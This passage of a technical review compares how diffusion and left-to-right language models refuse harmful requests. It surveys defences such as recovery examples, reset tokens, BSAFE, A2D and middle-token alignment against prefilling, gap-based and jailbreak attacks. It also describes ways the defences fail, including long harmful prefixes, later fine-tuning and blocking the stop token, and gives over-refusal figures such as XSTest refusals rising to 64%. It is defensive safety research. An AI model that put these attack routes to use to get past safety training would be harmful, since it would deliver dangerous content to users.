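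Their explanation is that a token next to existing text is easier to predict than one in the middle of a blank stretch. At the start, the only existing text is the user's message, so the easiest position is usually the one right after it. Once the model commits a token there, the next easiest position is the one beside that token.

An average over four tokens can hide some jumps in order, but the overall direction is clear, and early in time usually also means early in the text. Wang and colleagues likewise observed that "sorry" and "can't" most often became top predictions within the first 8% of steps and the first 2% to 8% of positions. In everyday use, a masked diffusion model's refusals can therefore look much like a left-to-right model's.

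Mo and colleagues had four models fill in 256-token responses in six different orders. When the whole response started out masked, at most 2% of responses were harmful under any order, averaged over the models. This suggests that refusal in these models doesn't depend on writing the opening first, and that the request alone is enough to make a refusal likely, whichever position they fill first.

The results for two of these orders are weak evidence, though. Mo and colleagues attribute some of the low rates under random order to poorer text. Dream tends to produce only end-of-text tokens when it generates from right to left, which would also make it look safe.

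### Writing in blocks

Many diffusion models are restricted in the order they can fill in a response. In *block-by-block* generation, the software divides the response into blocks and finishes each one before starting the next, though the model can still fill the positions within a block in any order. *AdaBlock-dLLM* (2025), which proposes a way to vary block size, notes that LLaDA commonly works like this. Blocks therefore impose some left-to-right order, even if the model would otherwise fill the positions in a different order.

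They also bring back the problem of depth. With four blocks of 64 tokens, 192 tokens are already fixed when the model starts the last block. If those tokens contain a harmful answer, the model is in much the same position as a left-to-right model 192 tokens into a harmful answer. The early steps of the last block are early only within that block, and Jeung and colleagues' evidence suggests that the aligned and base models would mostly agree by then.

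*Blockwise SFT for Diffusion Language Models* (2025) identifies a mismatch between training and generation that could make this worse. Ordinary fine-tuning hides tokens throughout an example, so the model often predicts a token with some of the later text visible. In block-by-block generation, the model has the complete text before the current block and nothing after it. A model might therefore learn to complete a refusal using later text that it won't have when it generates a response.

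Block size seems to matter little, at least for responses that start fully masked. Mo and colleagues varied it from 16 to 128 tokens and saw only slight changes in harmful output. However, their models nearly always refused at the outset, so the test rarely covered blocks that follow a harmful one.

### When committed tokens can still change

Some diffusion models can change tokens they have already committed. *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes masked models from *uniform-state* models, which have no mask token. A uniform-state model starts from random words and can replace any of them at any step. Some software for masked models also puts masks back over committed tokens so that the model can predict them again.

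Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, an open-weight model from 2026, combines uniform-state diffusion with block-by-block generation. *One Block Ahead* (2026), a study of how to speed up the model, describes it as the only known model that does both. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the model refines 256 tokens at a time, in about 12 steps on average and 48 at most. At each step, the software keeps the most certain predictions and replaces the other positions with new random tokens. Kept predictions can still change in later steps, but once a block is finished, its tokens are frozen.

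A typical refusal fits easily into one such block. Early choices within the block are provisional, so the model could reject a refusal word at one step and choose it at a later one. It could also remove a refusal already in place before the user sees it.

Experiments with harmless questions show that such reversals happen. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer before the reasoning. At step 4, its top prediction for the answer was 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning and the answer changed to 8. The model had used later text to correct earlier text, which a left-to-right model can't do.

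In other cases, the model settled on a wrong answer early and didn't correct it, even though the software allowed it to. Engels and colleagues suggest that correction may depend on the model staying uncertain about the answer until its reasoning is complete. If the same is true of refusals, early steps could have a lasting influence on safety even when later steps can change their output.

Engels and colleagues also found that DiffusionGemma predicts the length of its response before most of the words. When they asked for two sentences about photosynthesis, the model predicted with near certainty after one step that everything beyond position 55 would be padding, and the final response had 50 tokens. This makes it more plausible that part of the early divergence in LLaDA reflects a prediction that the response will be short.

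Results from LLaDA and Dream may not carry over to commercial diffusion models such as Inception Labs' Mercury 2, which is much more capable. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* reports that Mercury 2 scored 79.4% on a coding benchmark where a 100-billion-parameter version of LLaDA scored 39.4%. Tracing refusal words as Wang and colleagues did requires the model's predictions at every step, but outside researchers can use Mercury 2 only through an interface.

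DiffusionGemma would allow a better test. Google DeepMind made it by retraining Gemma 4, a left-to-right model that had already been through its final training, and it can still write from left to right with the same weights. Researchers could give it the same harmful requests and fixed phrases in both diffusion and left-to-right modes. Any difference in refusal would then come from how the model generates text, because its training would be identical.

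## Can a left-to-right model be trained to stop at any point?

Unlike DiffusionGemma, an ordinary left-to-right model can't revise what it has written, so if its response starts badly, training can only change what it writes next. Researchers have therefore added examples that ordinary safety training lacks, in which a response starts harmfully but doesn't continue that way. Some of these examples teach the model to refuse partway through a response, and others teach it to mark harmful text so that the software can remove it.

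### Refusals that follow a harmful beginning

Qi and colleagues call their version *safety recovery examples*. Each one combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model reads the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and training raises the probability of the refusal from that point:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln \pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

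The harmful tokens serve only as context, so the model learns to break off a harmful answer without learning to write one. In half of the examples $k$ is zero, which makes them ordinary refusals. In the rest, $k$ is drawn uniformly from 1 to 100. The second term covers harmless instructions $x'$ with answers $y'$ that the original model wrote, which preserves the model's ordinary behaviour.

The safety data consisted of 256 such triples. In one pass through them, about 128 include harmful text, spread over 100 possible lengths, so the model trains on little more than one example per length on average. Llama-2-7B-Chat still learned to stop partway through a harmful response. With 5 to 40 harmful tokens already in the response, its attack success rate was between 2.8% and 4.5%, down from as high as 57.0% before this training.

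The training also helped against attacks that didn't appear in the data. Under varied sampling settings, the attack success rate on HEx-PHI fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. Against adversarial suffixes, strings that an algorithm finds and adds to a request, it fell only from 36.5% to 18.4%. Helpfulness fell slightly. A judge preferred the original model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 51.8% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the retrained model.

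Meta hasn't published its full training process for Llama 2, so Qi and colleagues added the examples to a model that was already aligned. Their results don't show how well the method would work if it were used from the start of safety training.

### A refusal target after every token

A recovery example contains one turn from harm to refusal. A model could turn back at any of 200 places in a 200-token answer, but each pass trains it at only one of them. *Decoupled Refusal Training*, the method that *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* proposes, adds a second term to cover the others:

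$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{<k})\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|h|}\ln\pi_\theta(\text{sorry}\mid x,h_{<t})\Big]$$

The first term is a recovery example, except that $k$ can be anything up to the full length of the harmful answer. The second makes "sorry" the target for the next token at every position in that answer. A transformer computes a prediction at every position anyway, so training on 200 targets takes little more computation than training on one. The second term trains only the first word of the refusal, so the model learns the rest of the refusal from the first term.

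Without this training, the model would assign a very low probability to "sorry" in the middle of an answer, so every position gives a strong training signal. The chance of stopping at each token can also be small, because it accumulates over the answer. At 5% per token, the model would finish a 100-token harmful answer only 0.6% of the time.

Yuan and colleagues trained models on 3,000 harmful instructions, with refusals from GPT-3.5 and harmful answers from a Llama 3 model they had deliberately made unsafe. They mixed in 60,000 ordinary instruction examples. People then judged the trained models' responses to six kinds of attack. The table gives average attack success rates and average scores on three helpfulness tests.

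| Model | Attack success, before | After | Helpfulness, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-MoE | 79.1% | 8.7% | 70.0 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70.6% | 8.8% | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.9% | 2.2% | 89.3 | 87.0 |

In the first two rows, "before" means a base model after ordinary instruction and safety training on comparable data. In the third, it means Meta's official release. The Mistral averages don't match the paper's own figures for the six attacks, which average 77.1% and 12.6%, but the improvement is large either way.

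Testing each term separately on Llama-3-70B shows how much the extra targets contribute. Two of the attacks present the harmful request as a completion task, one in code and the other in plain text.

| Training | Code completion | Text completion | Average of six attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary refusals | 86.0% | 95.0% | 70.6% |
| With recovery examples | 88.0% | 25.0% | 47.3% |
| With "sorry" at every position | 28.0% | 5.0% | 14.6% |
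| With both | 21.5% | 4.0% | 8.8% |

Recovery examples helped greatly with text completion but not with code completion, where the harmful content appears only after the model has written some code. Targets at every position helped with both.

The new training also moved refusals later in the response. In safe responses, 50% to 55% of the refusal words came after the start, compared with about 20% after ordinary training. With the "sorry" targets, 22.3% of responses had a refusal word after the thirtieth token. A late refusal could follow harmful instructions, so Yuan and colleagues also counted any response with at least one harmful step as a failure. The results barely changed, which means the model nearly always refused before giving such a step.

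The researchers also trained a model with DPO on the same safe and harmful responses. This reduced the success of most attacks but didn't help with code completion. The rejected responses in DPO contain the middle of harmful answers, so refusal can't stay shallow only because the data lacks such text. The model also seems to need an example of a response that starts out harmful and then changes to a refusal.

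### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

Recovery examples always put the harmful text at the start of the response. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* found that models trained this way are less reliable when the harmful text comes after part of a refusal. The paper proposes *adversarial safety alignment*, which looks for the model's weakest point and trains it there:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln\pi_\theta(r\mid\tau^\star)\big],\qquad \tau^\star=\arg\max_{\tau\in\mathcal{A}}\,\Phi_\theta(\tau)$$

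Here $\tau$ is a request with a partly written response. The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains 32 of these, each made by cutting off a refusal at a random position and adding 50 tokens of a harmful answer. The score $\Phi_\theta$ compares the average log-probability per token of continuing the harmful answer with that of the most likely of four short refusals. Training uses the candidate with the highest score, which is the one where the model most strongly favours continuing.

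As the model's weak points change during training, the training examples change to match them. This takes extra computation, because each example requires scoring 32 harmful continuations and 128 refusals before the model can learn from it.

The next table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat after three kinds of training on the data that Qi and colleagues released. Each recovery example in this comparison had 50 harmful tokens.

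| Training | 25 harmful tokens, mid-refusal | 100, mid-refusal | 25, at the start | 100, at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals only | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Recovery examples | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Worst of 32 positions | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Adversarial training did much better than recovery examples when the harmful text came mid-refusal, but no better when it came at the start. The mid-refusal result also held for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. When the harmful text came at the start, adversarial training did better than recovery examples for Llama with longer harmful passages, but worse for Gemma at every length.

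The new method both moves the harmful text and picks the worst position for it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either change. Choosing positions at random might have worked nearly as well.

The results also suggest that depth does not fully describe what these models learn. The adversarially trained model failed 21.2% of the time when 100 harmful tokens came at the start of its response, but 5.9% when they came in the middle of a refusal, even though it was then further into the response. It had learned to recover in contexts like those in its training, where part of a refusal usually came first.

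### Withdrawing the whole response

A late refusal leaves the harmful beginning in the response. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce a special reset token when a response has become unsafe. The model then starts a new response, and the software discards everything before the token. The discarded text stays in the model's context, which may help it write a safer second attempt.

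The training has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to follow an unsafe beginning with the reset token and a safe response $y^+$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\pi_\theta(\text{reset},\,y^+\mid x,\,\text{start of }y^-)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\big]$$

A safety classifier checks that the chosen beginning of the unsafe response $y^-$ already contains unsafe content. The second stage is DPO with two kinds of pairs. In one, the preferred response starts unsafely, resets and becomes safe, while the rejected response stays unsafe. In the other, the preferred response is safe throughout, while the rejected one starts safely, resets and becomes unsafe. The second kind discourages unnecessary resets. The data contained 1,367 safety pairs and 12,260 ordinary ones.

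The first stage achieved little by itself. Llama-3-8B reset in 0.2% of its responses to 1,033 harmful prompts, and 4.8% of its responses were unsafe, compared with 5.3% for a model trained without resets. After DPO, it reset in 49.9% of responses, and the share that were unsafe fell to 1.5%. When responses began with a short agreement to help, 2.6% were unsafe.

DPO alone doesn't explain this. A comparison model trained with DPO on the same data but without resets was unsafe 5.2% of the time on plain requests and 85.0% of the time after an agreement to help. This fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that DPO worked much better when the preferred response itself contained the turn from harm to safety.

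Resets also helped when models sampled their words at random. When Llama answered each prompt ten times, at least one answer was unsafe for 66% of prompts without resets and 16% with them. But one kind of long jailbreak prompt still succeeded 37% of the time, perhaps because it was unlike anything in the training data.

### Withdrawing only the faulty part

Discarding a whole response makes sense when the model should have refused, but it is wasteful when pages of correct code contain one offensive comment. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models to edit instead. The model writes a marker, copies the faulty passage, writes a second marker and a replacement, and then continues. Each kind of violation has its own markers, so an operator can make each kind of correction more or less likely.

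A 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model generated 128,000 question-answer pairs in which harmful passages could appear anywhere. On 100 test responses that turned harmful partway through, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B continued with harmful text 52% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained with a reset method and 9% for the BSAFE model.

Two things weaken this comparison. The test responses had the same form as BSAFE's training examples, and the paper credits the reset method to Qi and colleagues, whose recovery examples don't use a reset token. But the BSAFE model also did well on responses from outside that dataset. On prefilled HEx-PHI responses, its attack success rate was 5.7%, compared with 61.0% for the instruction-tuned model.

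Training on BSAFE's kind of data hardly changed mathematics scores, but it made other answers worse. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) compared a model trained this way with an ordinary instruction-tuned one. A judge preferred the BSAFE-style model's answers only 28.2% of the time. Sel and colleagues think the generated examples were too generic. They instead took good answers from the model they were going to train and inserted harmful passages, so each correction already had a natural continuation. This raised the figure to 49.4%.

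They also simplified the correction. The model outputs the kind of violation and the number of tokens to withdraw instead of copying out the passage, which saved about 73 tokens per correction compared with BSAFE.

After supervised training on 300,000 examples, the models went through reinforcement learning on their own responses. Another language model identified harmful passages and assigned rewards.

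| What the model did | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Wrote a safe response without withdrawing anything | +1.0 |
| Withdrew a harmful passage and continued well | +1.0 |
| Withdrew a harmful passage but continued badly or unsafely | −0.2 |
| Withdrew a harmless passage | −0.5 |
| Left harmful text in the response | −1.0 |

Under these rewards, withdrawing a passage is better than keeping it when the probability $p$ that it is harmful is above about 43%, assuming the model can always continue well. The expected reward is $1.5p-0.5$ for withdrawing the passage and $1-2p$ for keeping it. The rewards also give the same score for writing harmful text and then withdrawing it as for never writing it, which is reasonable only if nobody sees the withdrawn text.

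Sel, Keshava and colleagues tested five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with one to nine billion parameters. The table gives the range of attack success rates.

| Training | Plain harmful requests | Harmful text partway through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction tuning | 24–28% | 68–81% |
| Reinforcement learning without backtracking | 22–25% | 61–72% |
| Supervised backtracking | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| Supervised backtracking, then reinforcement learning | 1–2% | 3–7% |

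Reinforcement learning without backtracking did little for responses that had already turned harmful, as one would expect if models rarely produce such text while training on their own responses. The supervised examples provided nearly all the protection in those cases, and reinforcement learning then made a large difference on plain requests.

Sel, Keshava and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning also makes models less likely to write harmful text. Their test indicates that this accounts for little of the improvement. When they prevented a trained model from producing the withdrawal signal, its attack success rate on plain requests rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the instruction-tuned model's 24%. Preventing withdrawals only in the middle of responses raised the rate to 7%.

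The method didn't need a near-perfect critic. With one that was 82% accurate instead of about 98%, the rate on plain requests was 2% to 4%. Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within half a point of the original models'. The main drawback was the computation required, about 800 GPU-hours per model.

The paper also reports large improvements against adversarial suffixes and varied sampling settings. But its four baseline rates for these attacks are identical to those Qi and colleagues measured for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The comparison may therefore involve two different models, so it is weaker evidence than the tests in the table.

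### What the user sees

Chat services usually *stream* a response, showing each word as the model writes it, so a user could read or copy harmful text before the service removes it.

A reset can come at any point in a response and remove everything before it, so the software can keep discarded text from the user only by holding back the whole response until it is complete. In the system Zhang, Chi and colleagues describe, the software removes the discarded text before it returns the final output. In their tests on harmful prompts, resets delayed the first useful token by about a second on average and reduced the number of useful tokens per second by about 12%. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of the delay with little loss of safety.

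Withdrawing a set number of tokens works better with streaming. Sel, Keshava and colleagues suggest a small buffer that keeps the display slightly behind the model. Suppose the display is 60 tokens behind and the model writes a harmful passage of 40 tokens, then immediately withdraws it. The passage never reaches the screen, and the user notices at most a short pause. If the passage were 100 tokens long, its first 40 tokens would appear and then vanish. At 50 tokens per second, this buffer would delay the whole response by 1.2 seconds.

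The software hides the withdrawn harmful text but doesn't erase it from the model's context, so anyone running an open-weight model can read it. The withdrawal is still useful if it stops the model from writing more. A recovery refusal leaves the harmful beginning visible to every user, but it requires no special handling by the software.

### What happens after 500 harmful tokens

Recovery training covers harmful beginnings of limited length, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this limits its protection. They tested a version of Gemma-2-9B trained on recovery examples by starting its responses with 500 harmful tokens, and the table shows how often it refused. Their own method restores refusals without retraining by inserting assistant headers.

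| Benchmark | Original model | Trained on recovery examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 58.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 56.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 61.3% |
| HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 47.0% |

Zhang and colleagues describe an arms race in which refusals fail again whenever the harmful beginning of a response is longer than those in training. They attribute this to a conflict between ordinary instruction training, which rewards smooth continuation, and recovery training, which rewards abrupt breaks.

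Refusal rates of 47% to 61% are far too low to rely on, but "collapse" overstates the result for this model. The method uses at most about 100 harmful tokens in training, and at five times that length the model still refused about half the time, while the original model almost never did. The true refusal rate may be higher because the test checked only the next 50 tokens.

The depth seen in training affects how much protection a model has at each depth, but protection declines gradually, starting before the training limit. In the Llama-2 experiment where recovery examples always had 50 harmful tokens, the attack success rate was 3.8% after 25 harmful tokens, 9.0% after 50, 13.2% after 75 and 20.9% after 100.

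Decoupled Refusal Training covers every position in a harmful answer, but it provides no examples beyond the end of that answer. Longer answers would extend the range, and computation would grow roughly in proportion to their length. Yuan and colleagues didn't measure refusal after 500 harmful tokens, and the latest refusals they describe come after the thirtieth token. The two papers on withdrawing part of a response don't break down their results by depth. It is therefore unknown whether any of these methods would work better than recovery examples at 500 tokens.

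Longer examples might not be enough, because models also fail at token positions that training covered. One kind of jailbreak succeeded 94% of the time against the recovery-trained Gemma and 92% against the original model. In these cases the model wrote the harmful answer itself, so it passed through the first 100 tokens, where it had been trained to stop and refuse. It probably didn't stop because every recovery example includes an openly harmful request. The model may have learned to go back to refusing such requests without learning to recognise harm in an answer to a disguised request.

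A more informative experiment would train copies of one model on answers of up to 100, 500 and 2,000 tokens, then test all of them at the same depths with both plain and disguised requests. If longer training answers helped only with plain requests, the model would still be relying on the request.

The evidence is also limited by model size. The largest model in these training studies is Llama-3-70B, from 2024. The adversarial and backtracking studies from 2026 used models with at most nine billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. All 50 open-weight models in a 2026 test were vulnerable to prefilling, so any recovery training their developers may have used did not eliminate the vulnerability.

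### Later fine-tuning can remove late refusals

Recovery training also wears off quickly. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma on ordinary instructions, 50 updates cut its refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that their recovery-trained Llama 2 withstood harmless fine-tuning better than the original model did. The two results are compatible because Qi and colleagues measured responses to plain requests, and a model can keep refusing at the start of a response while losing its ability to refuse later.

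Sel, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a BSAFE version of Gemma-2-9B on 100 harmful examples while limiting changes to its predictions for the opening tokens, as Qi and colleagues had done. This protected the model against plain requests, with an attack success rate of 5.3% on HEx-PHI, but the rate was 80.3% when responses began with harmful text.

They then moved the constraint to wherever the original BSAFE model gave its correction markers a combined probability above 1%. The rates were 3.3% for plain requests and 7.7% after harmful text. This constraint can apply anywhere in a response, but it works only if the model has already learned to mark harmful passages.

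### Refusing too often

A model that learns to break off harmful answers may also break off harmless ones. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama-3-70B refused 18.8% after ordinary safety training and 64.0% after Decoupled Refusal Training. Its helpfulness scores barely changed, because those tests covered mathematics, general knowledge and everyday instructions, which rarely sound dangerous.

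The "sorry" targets may be partly responsible. They begin at the first token, before the answer contains anything harmful, so the model can base its refusal only on the request. It may learn to refuse any request that resembles the harmful ones in its training data.

Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data lowered the refusal rate to 18.0%, while the average attack success rate rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. Yuan and colleagues measured the refusal rate on the rest of XSTest, so the improvement may be smaller for other kinds of borderline requests.

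The evidence is mixed on whether training on recovery examples increases unnecessary refusals. Gemma-2-9B refused 14.0% of XSTest requests before this training and 12.8% after it, but Zhang and colleagues report that the method substantially increased unnecessary refusals in other tests. Wang, Zhu and Cheng also found an increase for Llama-2-7B.

Backtracking can make false alarms less harmful, because a model that withdraws harmless text may still give a useful answer on its second attempt. On harmful prompts, the reset-trained Llama reset about half of its responses, while the comparison model was unsafe only about 5% of the time, so many of the resets were probably false alarms. It almost never reset on ordinary requests. Its score on a test of conversational helpfulness rose from 6.68 to 7.12, although a smaller Gemma model's score fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

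## Can a model that fills in any position be trained to refuse there?

Recovery training trains a left-to-right model to abandon a response that opens harmfully. A masked diffusion model can encounter harmful text before a gap, after it or on both sides, so it needs training on many more arrangements. Jeung and colleagues propose a training method, A2D ("any-order, any-step defense"), that creates these arrangements by hiding random parts of harmful responses. The model learns to put the end-of-text token in every hidden position, which in effect leaves the gap empty.

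### How A2D trains every position

Jeung and colleagues applied A2D to models that already had ordinary safety training. Each training step works like this:

1. Draw a request $x$ and a response $y$ from the data.
2. Draw a masking rate $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and hide each token of the response with that probability.
3. If the response is harmful, make the end-of-text token the target at every hidden position. Otherwise, make the original token the target.
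4. Adjust the model to raise the probability of the targets.

Only the targets for harmful responses differ from those in ordinary diffusion training. If training hides four words of a ten-word harmful answer, the model reads the other six and learns to predict end-of-text in all four gaps.

According to the paper's appendix, the data consisted of 1,733 harmful responses and 1,288 safe ones, though the main text gives a total of 30,000. Some of the safe responses answer requests that look harmful, so the model can't simply learn to stop whenever a request sounds dangerous.

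Random masking covers every order because any order of generation is a path through partly filled responses. For a response of $L$ tokens, the chance that training hides one particular set of $m$ positions is

$$\int_0^1\lambda^m(1-\lambda)^{L-m}\,d\lambda=\frac{1}{(L+1)\binom{L}{m}}.$$

Every number of hidden tokens is therefore equally likely, and so is every choice of which positions to hide for a given number. A2D sets a small minimum masking rate, which barely changes this. With a 100-token response, the model is trained with 90 tokens hidden as often as with 10, so late steps get as much training as early ones. Generating from left to right passes through the cases where the visible tokens form an unbroken run from the start of the response, and other orders pass through other cases.

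The model still has to generalise, since a 100-token response has about $10^{30}$ possible masks. The visible words in a harmful example all come from one harmful answer, and training doesn't deliberately include harmful text in the middle of a refusal, an arrangement that recovery-trained left-to-right models handled badly.

Jeung and colleagues interpret the result as a classifier built into the model. If $h$ is the probability that the visible context is harmful, the model gives end-of-text a probability of about $h$ and multiplies the probability of every other token by $1-h$. When $h$ is 0.9, a token that would have had a probability of 0.5 drops to 0.05. These probabilities are approximate because end-of-text also marks the end of harmless responses.

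### Results on LLaDA and Dream

The table gives attack success rates on 160 HarmBench requests. In the gap-based test, harmful text surrounds the positions the model must fill. "Refusal training" means further fine-tuning on ordinary refusals, and "preference training" is a version of DPO for diffusion models.

| Model and training | Plain requests | Refined jailbreaks | Disguised tasks | Harmful opening | Gap-based |
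| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA, original | 14.6% | 77.5% | 56.5% | 69.6% | 82.9% |
| LLaDA, refusal training | 5.0% | 65.4% | 41.7% | 65.8% | 79.6% |
| LLaDA, preference training | 2.5% | 32.3% | 19.2% | 9.0% | 45.0% |
| LLaDA, A2D | 2.1% | 12.3% | 16.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Dream, original | 0.2% | 11.0% | 41.5% | 64.0% | 84.4% |
| Dream, refusal training | 0.0% | 31.9% | 30.2% | 34.4% | 85.4% |
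| Dream, preference training | 0.0% | 4.0% | 28.5% | 12.7% | 68.1% |
| Dream, A2D | 0.0% | 3.8% | 9.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The refusal-trained models show that random masking isn't enough. Their training also hid random tokens, but the visible tokens came from refusals, so the models were never trained to refuse in a gap surrounded by harmful text. On the gap-based test, this training lowered LLaDA's rate by only three points and didn't lower Dream's at all.

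A2D also worked when Jeung and colleagues left a single sentence blank in an otherwise complete harmful response. After A2D training, Dream never filled the gap with harmful text, but after every other kind of training it did so more than 60% of the time. Across five generation orders, the A2D models' rates of harmful output on the gap-based test were between 0% and 3.8%. Order still mattered for the refined jailbreaks, where LLaDA's rate was 22.5% when it generated from left to right and 8.8% from right to left.

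The training did little harm to the models' abilities. LLaDA's average score fell from 66.6 to 66.2 on general tests and from 41.4 to 40.6 on mathematics and science questions, and rose from 32.6 to 35.0 on coding. Dream's scores fell by about a point on the first two and did not fall on coding. A training step takes as much computation as a step of ordinary fine-tuning and a third as much as a step of preference training.

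The evidence on false refusals is less clear. Jeung and colleagues report none on XSTest, although a method that looks for refusal phrases would miss a response that stops without one. They also tested the models on 70 long, harmless requests that sound dangerous. LLaDA answered 55.7% of these before A2D and 47.1% after it, a difference of six requests. The rate for LLaDA-1.5, a later version, rose from 45.7% to 54.3%. Dream answered only 14.3% before A2D and 12.9% after it.

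In *MaskForge*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built an independent version of A2D for Dream. It kept little protection under an adaptive test, and the model lost much of its coding ability. The original training left Dream's coding score unchanged, so the two versions must differ in some important way, and the low rates in the table may depend on details of the training.

### Stopping before the first word

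The end-of-text probability can also save time. A diffusion model normally runs all its denoising steps even if the result is a refusal. With A2D, the software can check the first masked position after one step and stop if the end-of-text probability there is above a threshold. Checking a later position would wrongly stop short answers such as "okay", which have end-of-text tokens after the first word.

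On 520 harmful AdvBench requests, a threshold of 0.9 made LLaDA-1.5 refuse six times faster, with false refusals on 1.6% of XSTest. A threshold of 0.8 made it 19.3 times faster, with somewhat more false refusals. If an immediate stop takes almost no time and every other response takes the full time, these speedups correspond to immediately stopping about 83% and 95% of the requests.

This check happens before the response contains any text, so it depends only on the request. For disguised requests, the end-of-text probability can start low and rise once the response becomes harmful. The model then fills the remaining positions with end-of-text tokens.

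### What if an adversary knows about the stop token?

Jeung and colleagues tested two kinds of added instruction meant to keep the model from stopping, and neither made the attacks more successful. On disguised tasks, the attack success rate against LLaDA was 17.5% without the instructions and about 13% with either of them. Against Dream, it fell from 9.4% to less than 4%. They conclude that the training suppresses harmful text in a distributed way that doesn't depend on one token's score.

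However, these tests changed only the request. Someone who runs an open-weight model also controls which tokens it can generate. If the classifier interpretation were exact, blocking the stop token would leave the other tokens with their original relative probabilities and remove the protection. Jeung and colleagues didn't test this or whether A2D survives later fine-tuning.

A2D also relies on mask tokens, but uniform-state models such as DiffusionGemma use random words instead. A similar method might replace parts of a harmful response with random words and train the model to predict end-of-text at every position, but the model would first have to tell the random words from the harmful ones. Yusuf and colleagues avoid retraining by steering the model's predictions away from a set of unsafe examples. They steer only at positions where the hidden state is closer to the average for harmful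 responses than to the average for safe ones. The method works with or without mask tokens.

### Protecting the middle instead of the opening

Xie and colleagues chose a particular place to protect. Their method, *middle-token safety alignment*, rewards a model for making a refusal likely somewhere between the 20th and 60th tokens of its response to a harmful request. At each training step, the software picks a refusal sentence $s^+$ and a harmful continuation $s^-$, slides each across this window and finds where the model thinks it fits best:

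$$R=\max_k\sum_j\ln q_\theta(s^+_j\text{ at }k+j)\;-\;\max_k\sum_j\ln q_\theta(s^-_j\text{ at }k+j)$$

Training raises $R$ while a KL penalty keeps the model close to the original. Each refusal ends with an end-of-text token, so the response should stop soon after even a harmful opening.

Xie and colleagues trained LLaDA on 3,000 harmful questions, rewarding refusals in the middle of the response. This took about 12 minutes on two GPUs. As a control, they trained another copy in the same way but rewarded refusals at the start. Averaged over eight jailbreaks on AdvBench, the attack success rate was 73.3% for the original model, 29.6% for the control and 6.8% for the model trained to refuse in the middle. The gap between the two trained models is good evidence that a later refusal can stop jailbreaks that get past the start of the response.

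The method assumes that an adversary can send any number of requests but can't place text in the response. Such an adversary can't easily control the middle of the response. Xie and colleagues used an optimisation method to try to make the original LLaDA write a chosen phrase, and it succeeded 33% of the time at the start and 2% at the 30th token. They also aimed three of the jailbreaks at the middle, as an adversary who knew of the defence might, and the success rates stayed between 3.8% and 5.1%.

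An adversary who can set parts of the response doesn't face this obstacle, and the gap-based test is outside the method's stated scope. The method also doesn't directly train the model to refuse at token 200. It changes which part of the response is protected, whereas A2D is meant to make the model refuse regardless of position.

Mathematics, general knowledge and coding scores fell by 0.5 to 2.4 points. Xie and colleagues didn't measure false refusals, a notable gap because all 3,000 training questions were harmful. Jailbreaks that hid the request in a story or split it into innocent-looking parts still succeeded about 14% of the time on HarmBench.

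### Committing refusal words early

Wang and colleagues leave the model's weights alone and change only which predictions the software keeps. Their method, *refusal-aware early commitment*, builds on their finding that refusal words often appear as predictions and then vanish. During the first eight denoising steps, the software watches the first eight positions. It commits a refusal word if such words meet three conditions for three steps in a row:

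- Their combined probability is above a low threshold.
- It is also higher than that of words such as "sure" and "here", by a small margin.
- At least one of them is among the ten most likely tokens.

The gains were modest. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench, where the original rates were highest.

| Model | Plain requests, before | After | Gap-based, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
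| LLaDA | 28.8% | 23.3% | 40.5% | 34.0% |
| Dream | 10.0% | 5.3% | 26.5% | 12.8% |

Scores on mathematics and news classification fell by at most half a point. The starting rates on the gap-based test are much lower than those Jeung and colleagues measured, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The choice of judge probably isn't the main reason for the difference, because two human evaluators put LLaDA's original rate on the JailbreakBench version at 12% and 14%, while Jeung and colleagues measured 87.5%.

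Wang and colleagues also tried an attack in which another model repeatedly revises the request after seeing the responses. Its success rate on LLaDA fell from 48% to 36%. This attack adapts to what the model writes but doesn't use the rule, and they report no test by an adversary who knows that the rule does nothing after the eighth position or the eighth step. Widening the window to 128 positions didn't improve safety in their tests and lowered news-classification accuracy from 82.2% to 77.2%.

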